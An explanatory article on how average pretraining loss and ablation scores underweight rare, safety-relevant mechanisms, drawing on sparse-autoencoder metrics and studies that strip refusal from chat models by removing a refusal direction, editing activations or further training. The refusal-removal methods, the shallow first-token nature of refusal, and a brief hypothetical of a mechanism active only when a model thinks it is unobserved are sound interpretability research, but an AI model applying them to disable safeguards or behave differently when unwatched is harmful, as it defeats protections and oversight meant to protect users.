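# Why average pretraining loss underweights rare, safety-relevant behaviour in language models

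## What is average pretraining loss, and how does it score a mechanism?

Average pretraining loss is the mean error in a language model's predictions of the next word or word fragment, measured on ordinary text of the kind it was trained on. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, use it to score a mechanism, a part of the model that they think does a particular job. They switch the mechanism off and measure how much the loss rises. Critics object that a mechanism can be very important for safety yet barely affect this score. They argue, for example, that the mechanism that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a bioweapon is active on so little text that removing it would barely change the average. Defenders answer that training built the entire model by reducing this loss, so the loss covers everything the model learned, including things nobody thought to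 look for.

### The loss on a single token, and its average

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss at that position depends on one of those probabilities, the one the model gave to the token that in fact came next:

loss = −ln p(token that came next)

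The loss uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A token's loss is zero when the model gives it a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose a text begins "She flew to New" and continues "York reluctantly". The model gives "York" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 nats, and "reluctantly" a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.00 nats. The average loss over the two tokens is 1.55 nats. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 4.7, which means that on average the model did as well as if it had been choosing among 4.7 equally likely tokens each time. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a loss of 2.54 nats for Google's Gemma-7B, a perplexity of about 13, on more than a million tokens of text held back from their own training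 runs.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss over a very large body of web pages, books and code. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Much of the behaviour that safety researchers care about takes its final shape in post-training, but the loss used to score it is computed on text typical of pretraining.

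Researchers compute the average over a sample of text, called the evaluation distribution, rather than all pretraining text, and the sample varies from paper to paper. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses Wikipedia articles. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of training text, so it averages over roughly 128,000 predictions.

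### Taking a mechanism out

People use "mechanism" loosely, for things of very different sizes. It can mean a single direction in the model's activations, an attention head (a unit that moves information from one position in the text to another), or an MLP block (which transforms the information at each position separately). It can also mean a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines as a sparse set of connected components that is causally responsible for a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring a model for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals, so it matters whether the field's scores can detect the relevant parts.

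To find out what a part of a model contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they run the model with that part's output overwritten. There are three common ways to do this.

- Zero ablation puts zeros in place of the output.
- Mean ablation puts in the output's average over a sample of text.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the same part produced on some other, randomly drawn text.

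The importance score is then a subtraction:

importance = loss with the mechanism removed − loss of the intact model

In the Gemma-7B figures that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published, zeroing the output of the whole MLP block at layer 13 raises the loss from 2.543 to 2.588, an importance of 0.045 nats. Zeroing the block at layer 27, the last layer, raises it to 26.1, an importance of more than 23 nats. Part of this five-hundredfold difference comes from replacing the output with zeros, so it doesn't show how much more of the model's computation the last block does.

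In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two effects of overwriting a part's output. Overwriting deletes whatever information the part carried about the current text, and an importance score should capture this deletion. But the replacement value can also mislead later layers, either by making them process the text as if it were a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. Their method searches for the constant replacement that does the least damage, on the reasoning that any further damage from another constant must be spoofing.

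Li and Janson tested their method on GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model has to supply the name "John". For the median head or block, the least-damage score was 33% of the mean-ablation score, 18% of the resample score and 11% of the zero-ablation score, so zero ablation overstated a typical component's importance about ninefold on this task. The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson compared the rankings with one from a more careful ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a near-identical sentence with other names. The correlation with this reference was only 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for their own method.

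The choice between zero and mean ablation does not always matter this much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores on those problems fell by about 41 points with zero ablation and 36 with mean ablation, while a separate measure, labelled GEN, fell by 1.0 either way. Removing five random heads lowered the maths score by about 6 points, with a spread nearly as large. Li and Subramani also repeated their circuit experiments with mean instead of zero ablation and reached the same conclusions. The maths heads are a small, harmless example of the safety critics' worry that a part can be decisive for one ability and barely affect another score.

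### Sparse autoencoders and the cost of splicing

Much of the argument about loss-based scores concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activations as a sum of a few active "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable concept. To score an SAE, they replace the real activations at one layer of the frozen model with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure the loss on the output.

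Delisle and Tan call the resulting rise in loss the splice cost. The standard recipe trains the SAE to copy the activations closely while using few features. The splice cost is not part of that training objective, but is used afterwards to check whether the copy kept the information the rest of the model relies on.

Splicing can also score the importance of a single feature. Delisle and Tan set one feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and compare the model's loss with its loss when running the complete SAE. In GPT-2, removing one feature can raise perplexity by 17%, or about 0.16 nats of loss. A feature with such a large effect may still be specific to one SAE rather than central to the model. Delisle and Tan tested this by training more SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features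 had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

Delisle and Tan trace the effect to a single direction in the model's activations that carries most of the variance, up to 99.9% of it. Each SAE builds that direction from a different handful of features, whose components in other directions cancel out. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only a feature's contribution outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage. The rise in loss is real, but it reflects how a particular SAE happened to split the direction among its features, so the top of the ranking is not a list of the model's key mechanisms. The effect did not appear in the two Gemma-2 models they tested, where 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred.

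### Loss recovered, and what counts as a wreck

A splice cost in nats is hard to judge by itself, so papers usually turn it into a percentage. Loss recovered places the spliced model on a scale that runs from a wrecked model, at 0%, to the intact one, at 100%:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the reconstruction − intact loss) / (loss when wrecked − intact loss)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 nats, the model with the SAE has 3, and the model with the layer's activations zeroed has 13. The SAE then recovers 1 − 1/11, or 91%, of the loss that zeroing adds. But perplexity has risen from about 7 to 20, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens instead of 7. That is a very large step backwards for a language model, and most readers would not expect it from a score of 91%. Critics therefore prefer to express the damage as effective compute, the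 training compute that would give a model the same loss as the damaged one.

The 91% loss recovered depends heavily on the wrecked model's loss of 13 nats. The same SAE, doing the same damage, would have recovered 50% if that loss had been 4 nats, 80% if it had been 7, and 96% if it had been 30.

Losses of that size do occur. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the underlying losses for their Gemma-7B SAEs, so we can compare them with the percentages. The rows below are their results for the older, standard type of SAE. The splice cost is the second column minus the intact loss of 2.543. The residual stream is the main channel, to which every layer adds its output.

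| Where the SAE sits | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Splice cost | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 3.185 | 16.155 | 0.642 | 95.3% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 3.185 | 30.359 | 0.642 | 97.7% |
| MLP output, layer 6 | 2.677 | 2.776 | 0.135 | 42.3% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.573 | 2.588 | 0.030 | 32.8% |

The SAEs in the residual stream increase the loss about twenty times as much as the SAE on the MLP output at layer 13, yet their percentages are about three times as high. Zeroing the residual stream removes nearly everything the model has computed so far, so the loss increase from zeroing, which is the denominator, is huge. Zeroing one MLP block increases the loss only a little, so any error in the SAE's reconstruction is large by comparison.

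The 30.4 is also odd because it is far worse than random guessing. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave each the same probability would have a loss of 12.45 nats. Zeroing the residual stream at the last layer produces exactly that loss. Zeroing it at layer 13 produces a much higher one, because the later layers still run on the zeros and make confident, wrong predictions. This is another case of spoofing, and it inflates the denominator of a score that people read as a grade.

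The SAE in the MLP row for layer 6 scored 42% with an average of only 0.2 active features per token. On at least four tokens in five, no feature was active and the reconstruction was a fixed vector. Much of the score probably measures how much better a sensible constant is than zero. A mean-ablation baseline would give no credit for that. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses one, replacing the activations with their average over the batch of text.

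Percentages can also exceed 100. At the attention output of layer 27, one SAE with almost no active features scored 121%, because the model did better with the reconstruction in place than without it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to a difference between their text and Gemma's pretraining data. On their text, replacing this output with its mean lowered the loss, so the component's mean-ablation importance was negative. A mechanism's importance in nats therefore depends on the text used to measure it, and changing the text can change even its sign.

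The percentage is still valid for comparing two SAEs at the same place in the same model on the same text. It only rescales the increase in loss from splicing in each SAE, so it ranks them correctly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues used it this way. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to compare layers or models, or treats a score above 90% as the share of the model's workings that the SAE captured.

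### KL divergence

Cross-entropy loss ignores every probability except the one on the token that came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the complete output of the altered model with that of the intact one. If the intact model gives token *t* the probability P(t) and the altered model gives it Q(t), then

KL = Σ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)]

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Imagine that the intact model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that an ablation changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the text continues with the first token, the loss is the same as before and the ablation scores zero. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

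KL divergence and loss each have advantages. KL divergence captures changes in the model's predictions even for tokens that didn't come next in the text, including changes in how the model is wrong. Some of those changes may be noise that doesn't need explaining, and the loss leaves them out. Li and Janson use the intact model's own predictions as their standard because the aim is to interpret that model. Chaudhry and colleagues report both measures.

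Averaging widens the difference, because an ablation can raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others, and these changes cancel in the mean. KL divergence is never negative, so its values can't cancel. *Copy Suppression (2023)* shows how large the effect of cancellation can be. It studies an attention head in GPT-2 small that mainly lowers the probability of tokens that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the preceding text. To test that description, the researchers removed everything else the head does and compared the result with removing the head completely. The description accounted for 82% of the head's effect when they measured the net change in loss, but 45% when they used absolute changes, which count rises and falls alike.

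## Why does averaging over tokens hide rare behaviour?

An importance score averages over every token in the evaluation text, including those on which the mechanism does nothing. Those tokens contribute zero to the average, and for a rare behaviour they make up nearly all of the text.

Let N be the number of tokens in the text. Suppose that removing the mechanism changes the loss on only n of them, by d nats on average. The changes add up to n × d, and dividing by N gives the score:

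importance = (n / N) × d = f × d

Here f is the share of tokens that the mechanism affects.

Suppose a model has two hypothetical mechanisms. Mechanism A helps slightly with something common, such as placing commas. It acts on 20% of tokens, and removing it raises the loss on each by 0.05 nats, so the average loss over all tokens rises by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 nats. Mechanism B starts the refusal when someone asks for help making a nerve agent. It acts on one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss there by 5 nats, so the average loss rises by 0.000005 nats. By this measure, A matters 2,000 times as much as B. But removing A only lowers the probability of a typical affected token from, say, 0.90 to 0.86, which no user would notice. Removing B lowers the probability of the token that opens the refusal from 0.90 to 0.006, so the model almost never refuses.

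The frequency f usually determines the result of such comparisons because it varies much more than the effect size d. Even random guessing gives Gemma a loss of only 12.45 nats, so d rarely goes far above 10, but there is no similar limit on how small f can be.

Published ablations show milder cases of an average hiding differences between tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removed the signal that a group of attention heads uses to pass on a token's position in the text. Loss rose by 0.0117 nats on average, but by 0.028 on tokens inside numbers, 0.016 on tokens that begin a word and 0.002 on punctuation. It fell by 0.006 on tokens that continue a word. This breakdown showed that the signal mainly supports counting and moving on to the next word, which the average could not have revealed.

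Researchers can only break a score down by categories they have thought of. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) scores attention heads by the rise in loss over 10,000 educational web documents, and splits the result by each token's position in the document. This breakdown suits a study of how models use earlier context, but it would not separate requests for nerve agents from other text.

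### How much text it takes to see a rare effect

The example so far assumes that the researcher knows f and d exactly. In practice, the researcher has only a sample of text, which may not include B's case. The chance of missing it in a sample of n tokens is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3 million tokens. A sample of 128,000 tokens, the size the expander-autoencoder study used, has only a 12% chance of including the case.

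Meeting the case once is enough only if removing B changes nothing else. Real ablations also nudge the loss up or down on most other tokens. Suppose this jitter averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The mean over n tokens then has a standard error of 0.1/√n, and B's score reaches two standard errors only when

n = (2 × 0.1 / 0.000005)² = 1.6 billion tokens

| Invented example | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
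|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens affected | 20% | 1 in a million |
| Mean change on those tokens | 0.05 nats | 5 nats |
| Importance score | 0.01 nats | 0.000005 nats |
| Tokens for a 95% chance of meeting one case | 14 | 3 million |
| Tokens for the score to reach two standard errors | 400 | 1.6 billion |

The amount of text required grows with the inverse square of the score, so a score 2,000 times smaller requires 4 million times as much text. Neighbouring tokens also tend to shift together, which makes the real requirement higher.

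The jitter of 0.1 nats is an assumption, and some comparisons produce much more. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two 1.4-billion-parameter models, one of which had extra training on text with randomly masked tokens. Their mean losses differed by only 0.03, but over 10 million tokens, the model with extra training had a loss at least 1 lower on 6.6% of tokens and at least 1 higher on 5.4%. Those tokens alone imply a standard deviation of at least 0.34 in the per-token difference, and at that level B would need about 19 billion tokens. Two separately trained models probably differ more than a model and a lightly ablated copy of itself, so this comparison is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

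Someone who already knows what B does can avoid most of this computation by measuring f and d separately. On text that calls for the refusal, a change of 5 nats is 50 times the jitter, so a handful of examples is enough to estimate d. They can estimate f by counting how often such text occurs, without running the ablated model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) treats measuring rare behaviour as estimating the tail of a distribution. It cites several works on importance sampling, which draws rare cases far more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight to correct for this.

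These methods reduce the compute needed for the estimate, but B's score is still 0.000005, so it stays at the bottom of the ranking. They also work only if the researcher suspects that B exists. Someone who ablates thousands of components to find out which ones matter doesn't know which text to oversample.

### How uneven the frequencies are

One in a million was an invented frequency. The best-known attempt to describe the real ones is by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They set out to explain why a language model's loss falls so smoothly as the model grows, when particular abilities often appear suddenly. Their hypothesis is that a model learns many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that each one is either learned or not. A well-trained model learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with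 which text calls on them follow a power law:

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where p_k is the share of tokens that need the k-th most common quantum. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, d, on every token that needs it. The k-th quantum then lowers the average loss by p_k × d, which is the importance formula again with d held constant. Adding up the quanta that a model has not yet learned gives a remaining loss proportional to n^−α after n quanta, which is the smooth curve that researchers observe. Many sudden gains average out to a gradual one.

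Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083, using six Pythia models of different sizes. With that value, their formula implies that the most common quantum would serve about 8% of tokens and the millionth about one token in 40 million. Yet all the quanta beyond the millionth would together account for about 30% of the possible reduction in loss. In this model, then, rare skills affect the average loss as a group, but any single one has almost no effect.

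The evidence that real text works this way is thin. The theory fitted a toy problem of 500 subtasks whose frequencies Michaud and colleagues had set to follow a power law. For real language, they grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly the model's weights would have to change to predict each one better. They could do this only for the smallest Pythia model, and used only tokens it already predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, since predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes.

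Later work has raised other problems. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the theory usually treats skills as independent, and that the quanta researchers find often don't match skills a person would recognise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. Xu and colleagues found that a formula in which model size and data interact fitted their results better than the quanta-based one. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for the smooth curves. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, they predicted how loss falls with more data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about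 the next token. Their predictions had no adjustable parameters and matched models they trained on two text collections. So a smooth loss curve is not in itself evidence for power-law skills.

In the most direct test so far, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss over training, using a fixed validation set. The loss typically stayed high, dropped within a fairly short interval and then levelled off. Adding up these drops at the times they occurred reproduced the smooth overall curve. This supports the idea that a smooth average hides many abrupt events, although fitting a single step to each token can't rule out smaller steps that Michaud and colleagues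 would have counted.

Wang and colleagues also compared seven kinds of text, including general web pages, maths and code. The median size of the drop ranged only from 0.79 to 0.86, but its timing differed. Models learned ordinary prose early and code late, and learned rare tokens later than common ones. If mechanisms also had effects of similar size, their scores would depend almost entirely on f. That is a large extrapolation, because none of the seven kinds of text is a rare behaviour, and the drop in loss when a model learns to predict a token may not equal the rise when someone removes one mechanism.

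### In what sense easy tokens dominate

Most of the intact model's mean loss comes from hard tokens, although critics of loss-based scores often say that easy tokens dominate such scores. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set. Losses near zero were by far the most common but added little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats.

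Easy tokens contribute much more to the gap in loss between an intact model and a wrecked one than to the intact model's own loss. Suppose half the tokens in a text are easy, with a loss of 0.02 nats each, and half are hard, with a loss of 5 nats each. The easy half supplies 0.4% of the intact model's total loss. If the model is wrecked so that it guesses at random, its loss is 12.45 nats on every token. That is an increase of 12.43 on each easy token and 7.45 on each hard one, so the easy half supplies 63% of the gap. Loss recovered is the share of this gap that a sparse autoencoder closes, so an autoencoder that restored the intact model's loss on every easy token and none of the hard ones would score 63%.

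A figure from Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, often comes up in this discussion. They took TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters that had already finished pretraining, and trained it on a further 15 billion tokens of maths web pages. After every billion tokens they measured its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. They then sorted those tokens by how the loss had changed:

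- 51% had a low loss throughout, and Lin and colleagues described them as already learned.
- 26% improved noticeably.
- 12% got worse.
- 11% had a high loss throughout.

A token counts as "low" if its loss changed by no more than 0.2 over the run and finished at or below the average, so the model could still be quite unsure of a token that counts as learned. The split also comes from one small model continuing its training on maths pages, and the shares would presumably differ for a model at the start of pretraining. Wang and colleagues, who followed training from the beginning, also found that models learn some tokens early, some late and some not at all.

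Lin and colleagues then trained only on the 60% of tokens where the model's loss most exceeded that of a reference model trained on high-quality maths text. Average accuracy on a set of maths benchmarks reached 38.1%, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training on the same pages. Loss on the tokens they left out rose significantly, which would push up the model's average loss over all tokens even though it was better at maths.

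Common tokens can also be hard to predict. *ESLM* (2025), a later method that also trains on selected tokens, tends to skip punctuation and common grammatical words when it selects by high loss. But Xu and colleagues found that at the positions where their extra training helped most, the correct next token was often something like "and", "of" or a comma. These tokens were hard to predict because of the text before them, such as a rare name, a mixture of scripts or a badly formatted web page.

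### Three reasons for a low score

A mechanism that matters for safety can get a low score for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: the behaviour is rare in the evaluation text, its words are easy to predict, or the behaviour does not occur in the text at all.

If the behaviour is rare, f is small and d may be large, as with mechanism B. A researcher can give more weight to the tokens where the behaviour occurs. Weighting B's token 2,000 times as heavily as the others would rank B equal with A, and any higher weight would rank B first. The researcher has to choose the weight by judging how much the behaviour matters, because it can't be derived from the loss. The researcher must also sample more of the relevant text, because weighting has no effect on a case that is missing from the sample.

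Loss weights have to be assigned by behaviour rather than by how rare each token is. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) looks for neurons that specialise in rare tokens by measuring how much removing each neuron changes the loss on those tokens. This is a sensible way to study rare words, although the study excluded the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently. The method would be of little use for studying refusals, which consist mostly of common words such as "I", "can't" and "help".

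The text of a rare behaviour can also be easy to predict because it consists largely of common words. When researchers compute the loss, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, not from its own output. After "I'm sorry, but I", almost any model will give "can't" a high probability, including one without its refusal mechanism. Suppose a refusal is 50 tokens long, only the first token depends on the mechanism, and a model without the mechanism has a loss of 5 nats on that token. This adds only 0.1 nats per token to the average over the refusal, even though the model would hardly ever produce that first token when writing its own reply. Reweighting can also help here if it gives more weight to the tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies. Only measurements can show whether refusal in real models is this concentrated.

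When the behaviour is absent from the text, f is zero, so the score is zero whatever the weight. Wikipedia articles contain no user requests, so a mechanism that acts only on a user's request scores zero there, however much it matters in a chatbot. A mechanism that acts only when the model detects that nobody is testing it also scores zero. The only remedy is different text, and finding or writing it requires some idea of what the behaviour is and what triggers it.

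Rare and absent behaviours look the same in a small sample. If a researcher checks 128,000 tokens and finds no case of a behaviour, it could still occur as often as once in 43,000 tokens (at 95% confidence), more than 20 times the frequency of mechanism B.

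## Does the loss change when refusal or dangerous knowledge is removed?

Removing a chat model's ability to refuse hardly changes its loss on ordinary text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed one internal direction from each of 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Before and after the removal, they measured each model's refusal score, the share of its replies to 100 harmful requests that contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". In Meta's Llama-3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01, while average loss on the Pile rose from 2.348 to 2.362 nats.

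A reply can contain no stock refusal phrase and still be harmless. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one modified model explained that the Earth is round. Arditi and colleagues therefore also ran every reply through a classifier that detects harmful content. For Llama-3 8B, the share of replies rated safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15, so most of the missing refusals had become harmful answers.

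Removing refusal changed the Pile loss by between −0.017 and +0.027 nats across the 13 models, and the change averaged 0.004. The loss fell in six models. Taken as an importance score, a fall would mean that the model predicts text slightly better without its ability to refuse. In figures published by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, zeroing one middle-layer MLP block in Gemma-7B raised the loss by 0.045, which is more than removing refusal did in any of the 13 models, although the text was different.

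Even the 0.014-nat rise in Llama-3 8B probably comes mostly from small effects on text unrelated to refusals. If removing the direction raised the loss by 5 nats at the start of each refusal, a refusal would have to begin about once every 360 tokens to raise the average loss by 0.014 nats. A general collection of web pages, books and code surely contains far fewer refusals than that.

Arditi and colleagues published these losses to show that the rest of the model still worked after removing the refusal direction, and the small change supports that. Ranking mechanisms' importance by the same losses would put the refusal direction near the bottom.

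### The loss followed side damage, not refusal

Arditi and colleagues measured loss on three collections of text. The first was the Pile. Some chat models behave badly on text that isn't formatted as a conversation, so the researchers added Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample replies, and computed the loss on the replies only. Even this text was unfamiliar to some models, so for the third collection each unmodified model wrote its own replies to 100 Alpaca instructions. The chat version of Gemma 7B had a loss of 5.975 on the Pile (a perplexity of nearly 400), 2.336 on Alpaca, and 0.201 on its own replies.

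None of the three was built to contain harmful requests. Typical Alpaca instructions ask for two benefits of going to college or for a Memorial Day speech, which would rarely trigger a refusal mechanism.

On the models' own replies, the loss rose in all 13 cases, by 0.003 to 0.068 nats. In Llama-3 8B it went from 0.195 to 0.213. The way the replies were generated explains this consistent rise more simply than the missing refusals do. The unmodified model chose its most probable token at every step, so its own loss on these replies is very low, and almost any change to the model will raise it.

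Arditi and colleagues also stopped Llama-3 8B from refusing by using a second kind of edit to its internal activations and by training it further.

| Llama-3 8B | Refusal score | Share of replies rated safe | Loss on the Pile | Loss on Alpaca | Loss on its own harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| One direction removed | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
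| Second kind of edit | 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Further training | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

All three changes nearly eliminated refusals, yet they raised the Pile loss by 0.014, 0.121 and 0.034 nats. The largest increase is nearly nine times the smallest because the changes did different amounts of damage to the model's handling of harmless text, so the increase doesn't measure how much of its ability to refuse the model lost. The second kind of change raised the Pile loss in all 13 models, by 0.040 to 0.338 nats. Arditi and colleagues think this is because it pushes the activations on harmless text far outside their usual range, which is close to what Li and Janson call spoofing.

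The changes rank differently in the Alpaca column. The second edit did not change the loss, and further training lowered it by 0.286 nats, perhaps because the replies used in that training resembled Alpaca's. By this measure, the version of Llama-3 8B that never refused was much better than the original.

### Would text full of refusals help?

Computing the loss on harmful requests followed by refusals is only a partial remedy. The evidence is that the refusal mechanism mostly affects the first few tokens of the reply, so averaging the loss over the whole reply dilutes its effect.

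*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared two chat models, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, with their base versions, which have had pretraining but no safety training. It paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models' predictions at each token of the answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat and base models made similar predictions.

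That comparison used harmful answers, so it doesn't show directly what happens within a refusal. A second experiment tests this more directly. The chat models began about 96% of their replies to the harmful requests with a stock phrase, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" for Llama and "I am unable" for Gemma. Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their replies with phrases of this kind and asked GPT-4 to judge the results. When the reply began "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. A model with no safety training will usually finish a refusal begun for it, presumably because refusals in ordinary writing also tend to continue as refusals. Safety training is needed mainly for the opening, and Arditi and colleagues could estimate whether a model would refuse from the odds of its first token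 alone.

The invented refusal in the previous section had 50 tokens, but one that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2 7B has 325. If the loss on its first token alone rose by 5 nats, the average loss over the reply would rise by 0.015 nats, about as much as Llama-3 8B's loss rose on the Pile (0.014 nats).

The rest of a refusal is also easy to predict. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared about 100,000 replies from each of three safety-training datasets with 100,000 general replies. In the safety replies, 5–15% of two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 21% in the general ones. For three-token sequences, the figures were 31–54% and 72%. They also measured perplexity with a family of 8-billion-parameter models at several stages of post-training. Safety replies had lower average perplexity than general replies,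 which they attribute to memorised stock phrases, but their perplexity varied more and had a longer tail of high values.

Even if a model has a low loss on refusals, removing the refusal mechanism could raise that loss substantially. The experiment with base models makes this unlikely for the words after the opening. Because the losses have a long tail, a low average can also include some replies that the model predicted poorly, and these may be the ones worth studying.

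Refusal does not have to be this shallow. Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to how developers train models to refuse. People who write example replies rarely write one that starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so the reward almost never penalises what would follow one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training scheme with a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Across three models, the staged scheme produced about three times as much suppression in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged scheme and 3.3 with the standard method.

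Removing refusal from a model trained in stages would probably change the loss on many more tokens of a harmful answer. An average-loss score therefore depends partly on how the developer taught the model to refuse, even when the request and the possible harm are the same.

### When removing refusal costs something else

Arditi and colleagues also gave the modified models six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On five of them, scores fell by less than 1% on average, though Qwen 7B's score fell by 6.3 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. All 13 models scored lower on the sixth, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, with drops of 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of these questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that chat models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs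 being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B replied that there was no conclusive evidence that UFOs were alien ships, while the modified version offered reasons why governments might hide the truth.

Removing refusal consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test related to refusal, while loss on the Pile rose in seven models and fell in six. But TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, so a researcher who saw only its scores would have had to look at individual questions to connect the drop with refusals.

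Arditi and colleagues then checked whether safety training creates the refusal direction. They compared four base models with their chat versions and found that, in both versions, activations aligned with the direction much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Pretraining had apparently already produced a representation of something like harmfulness, which post-training then connected to refusing. This partly supports the defenders of loss-based scores, because training on that loss produced the representation. But the connection to refusing is what matters for safety, and there is no particular reason to expect loss on pretraining text to reflect it. The comparison also shows only that the activations are similar, not that the base models use the direction for anything.

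Refusal may not be a single direction. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found distinct directions in Gemma-2 9B, about 75 degrees apart, for refusing harmful requests and for declining questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. Disabling the features tied to the first direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Disabling those tied to the second lowered refusals of questions about the model to 35% and lowered refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. They used only 10 to 20 test prompts per category and didn't measure loss. If the finding holds up, a single loss figure for "refusal" covers only part of what makes a model refuse.

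Reasoning models are a more serious exception. They write a long chain of thought before answering and can decide whether to refuse at any point in it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In one, which was trained to imitate a larger model's output, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. The difference between a reasoning model that refuses and one that doesn't may therefore extend well beyond the first few tokens.

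When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from these models, refusals fell sharply. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate on 487 test prompts dropped from 93.4% to 3.5%. The models also got worse at harmless work. Their scores on three difficult tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms, with declines in ten of the twelve comparisons. After one version of the removal, GPT-OSS-20B also failed to finish 40% of its chains of thought on a small set of harmful prompts.

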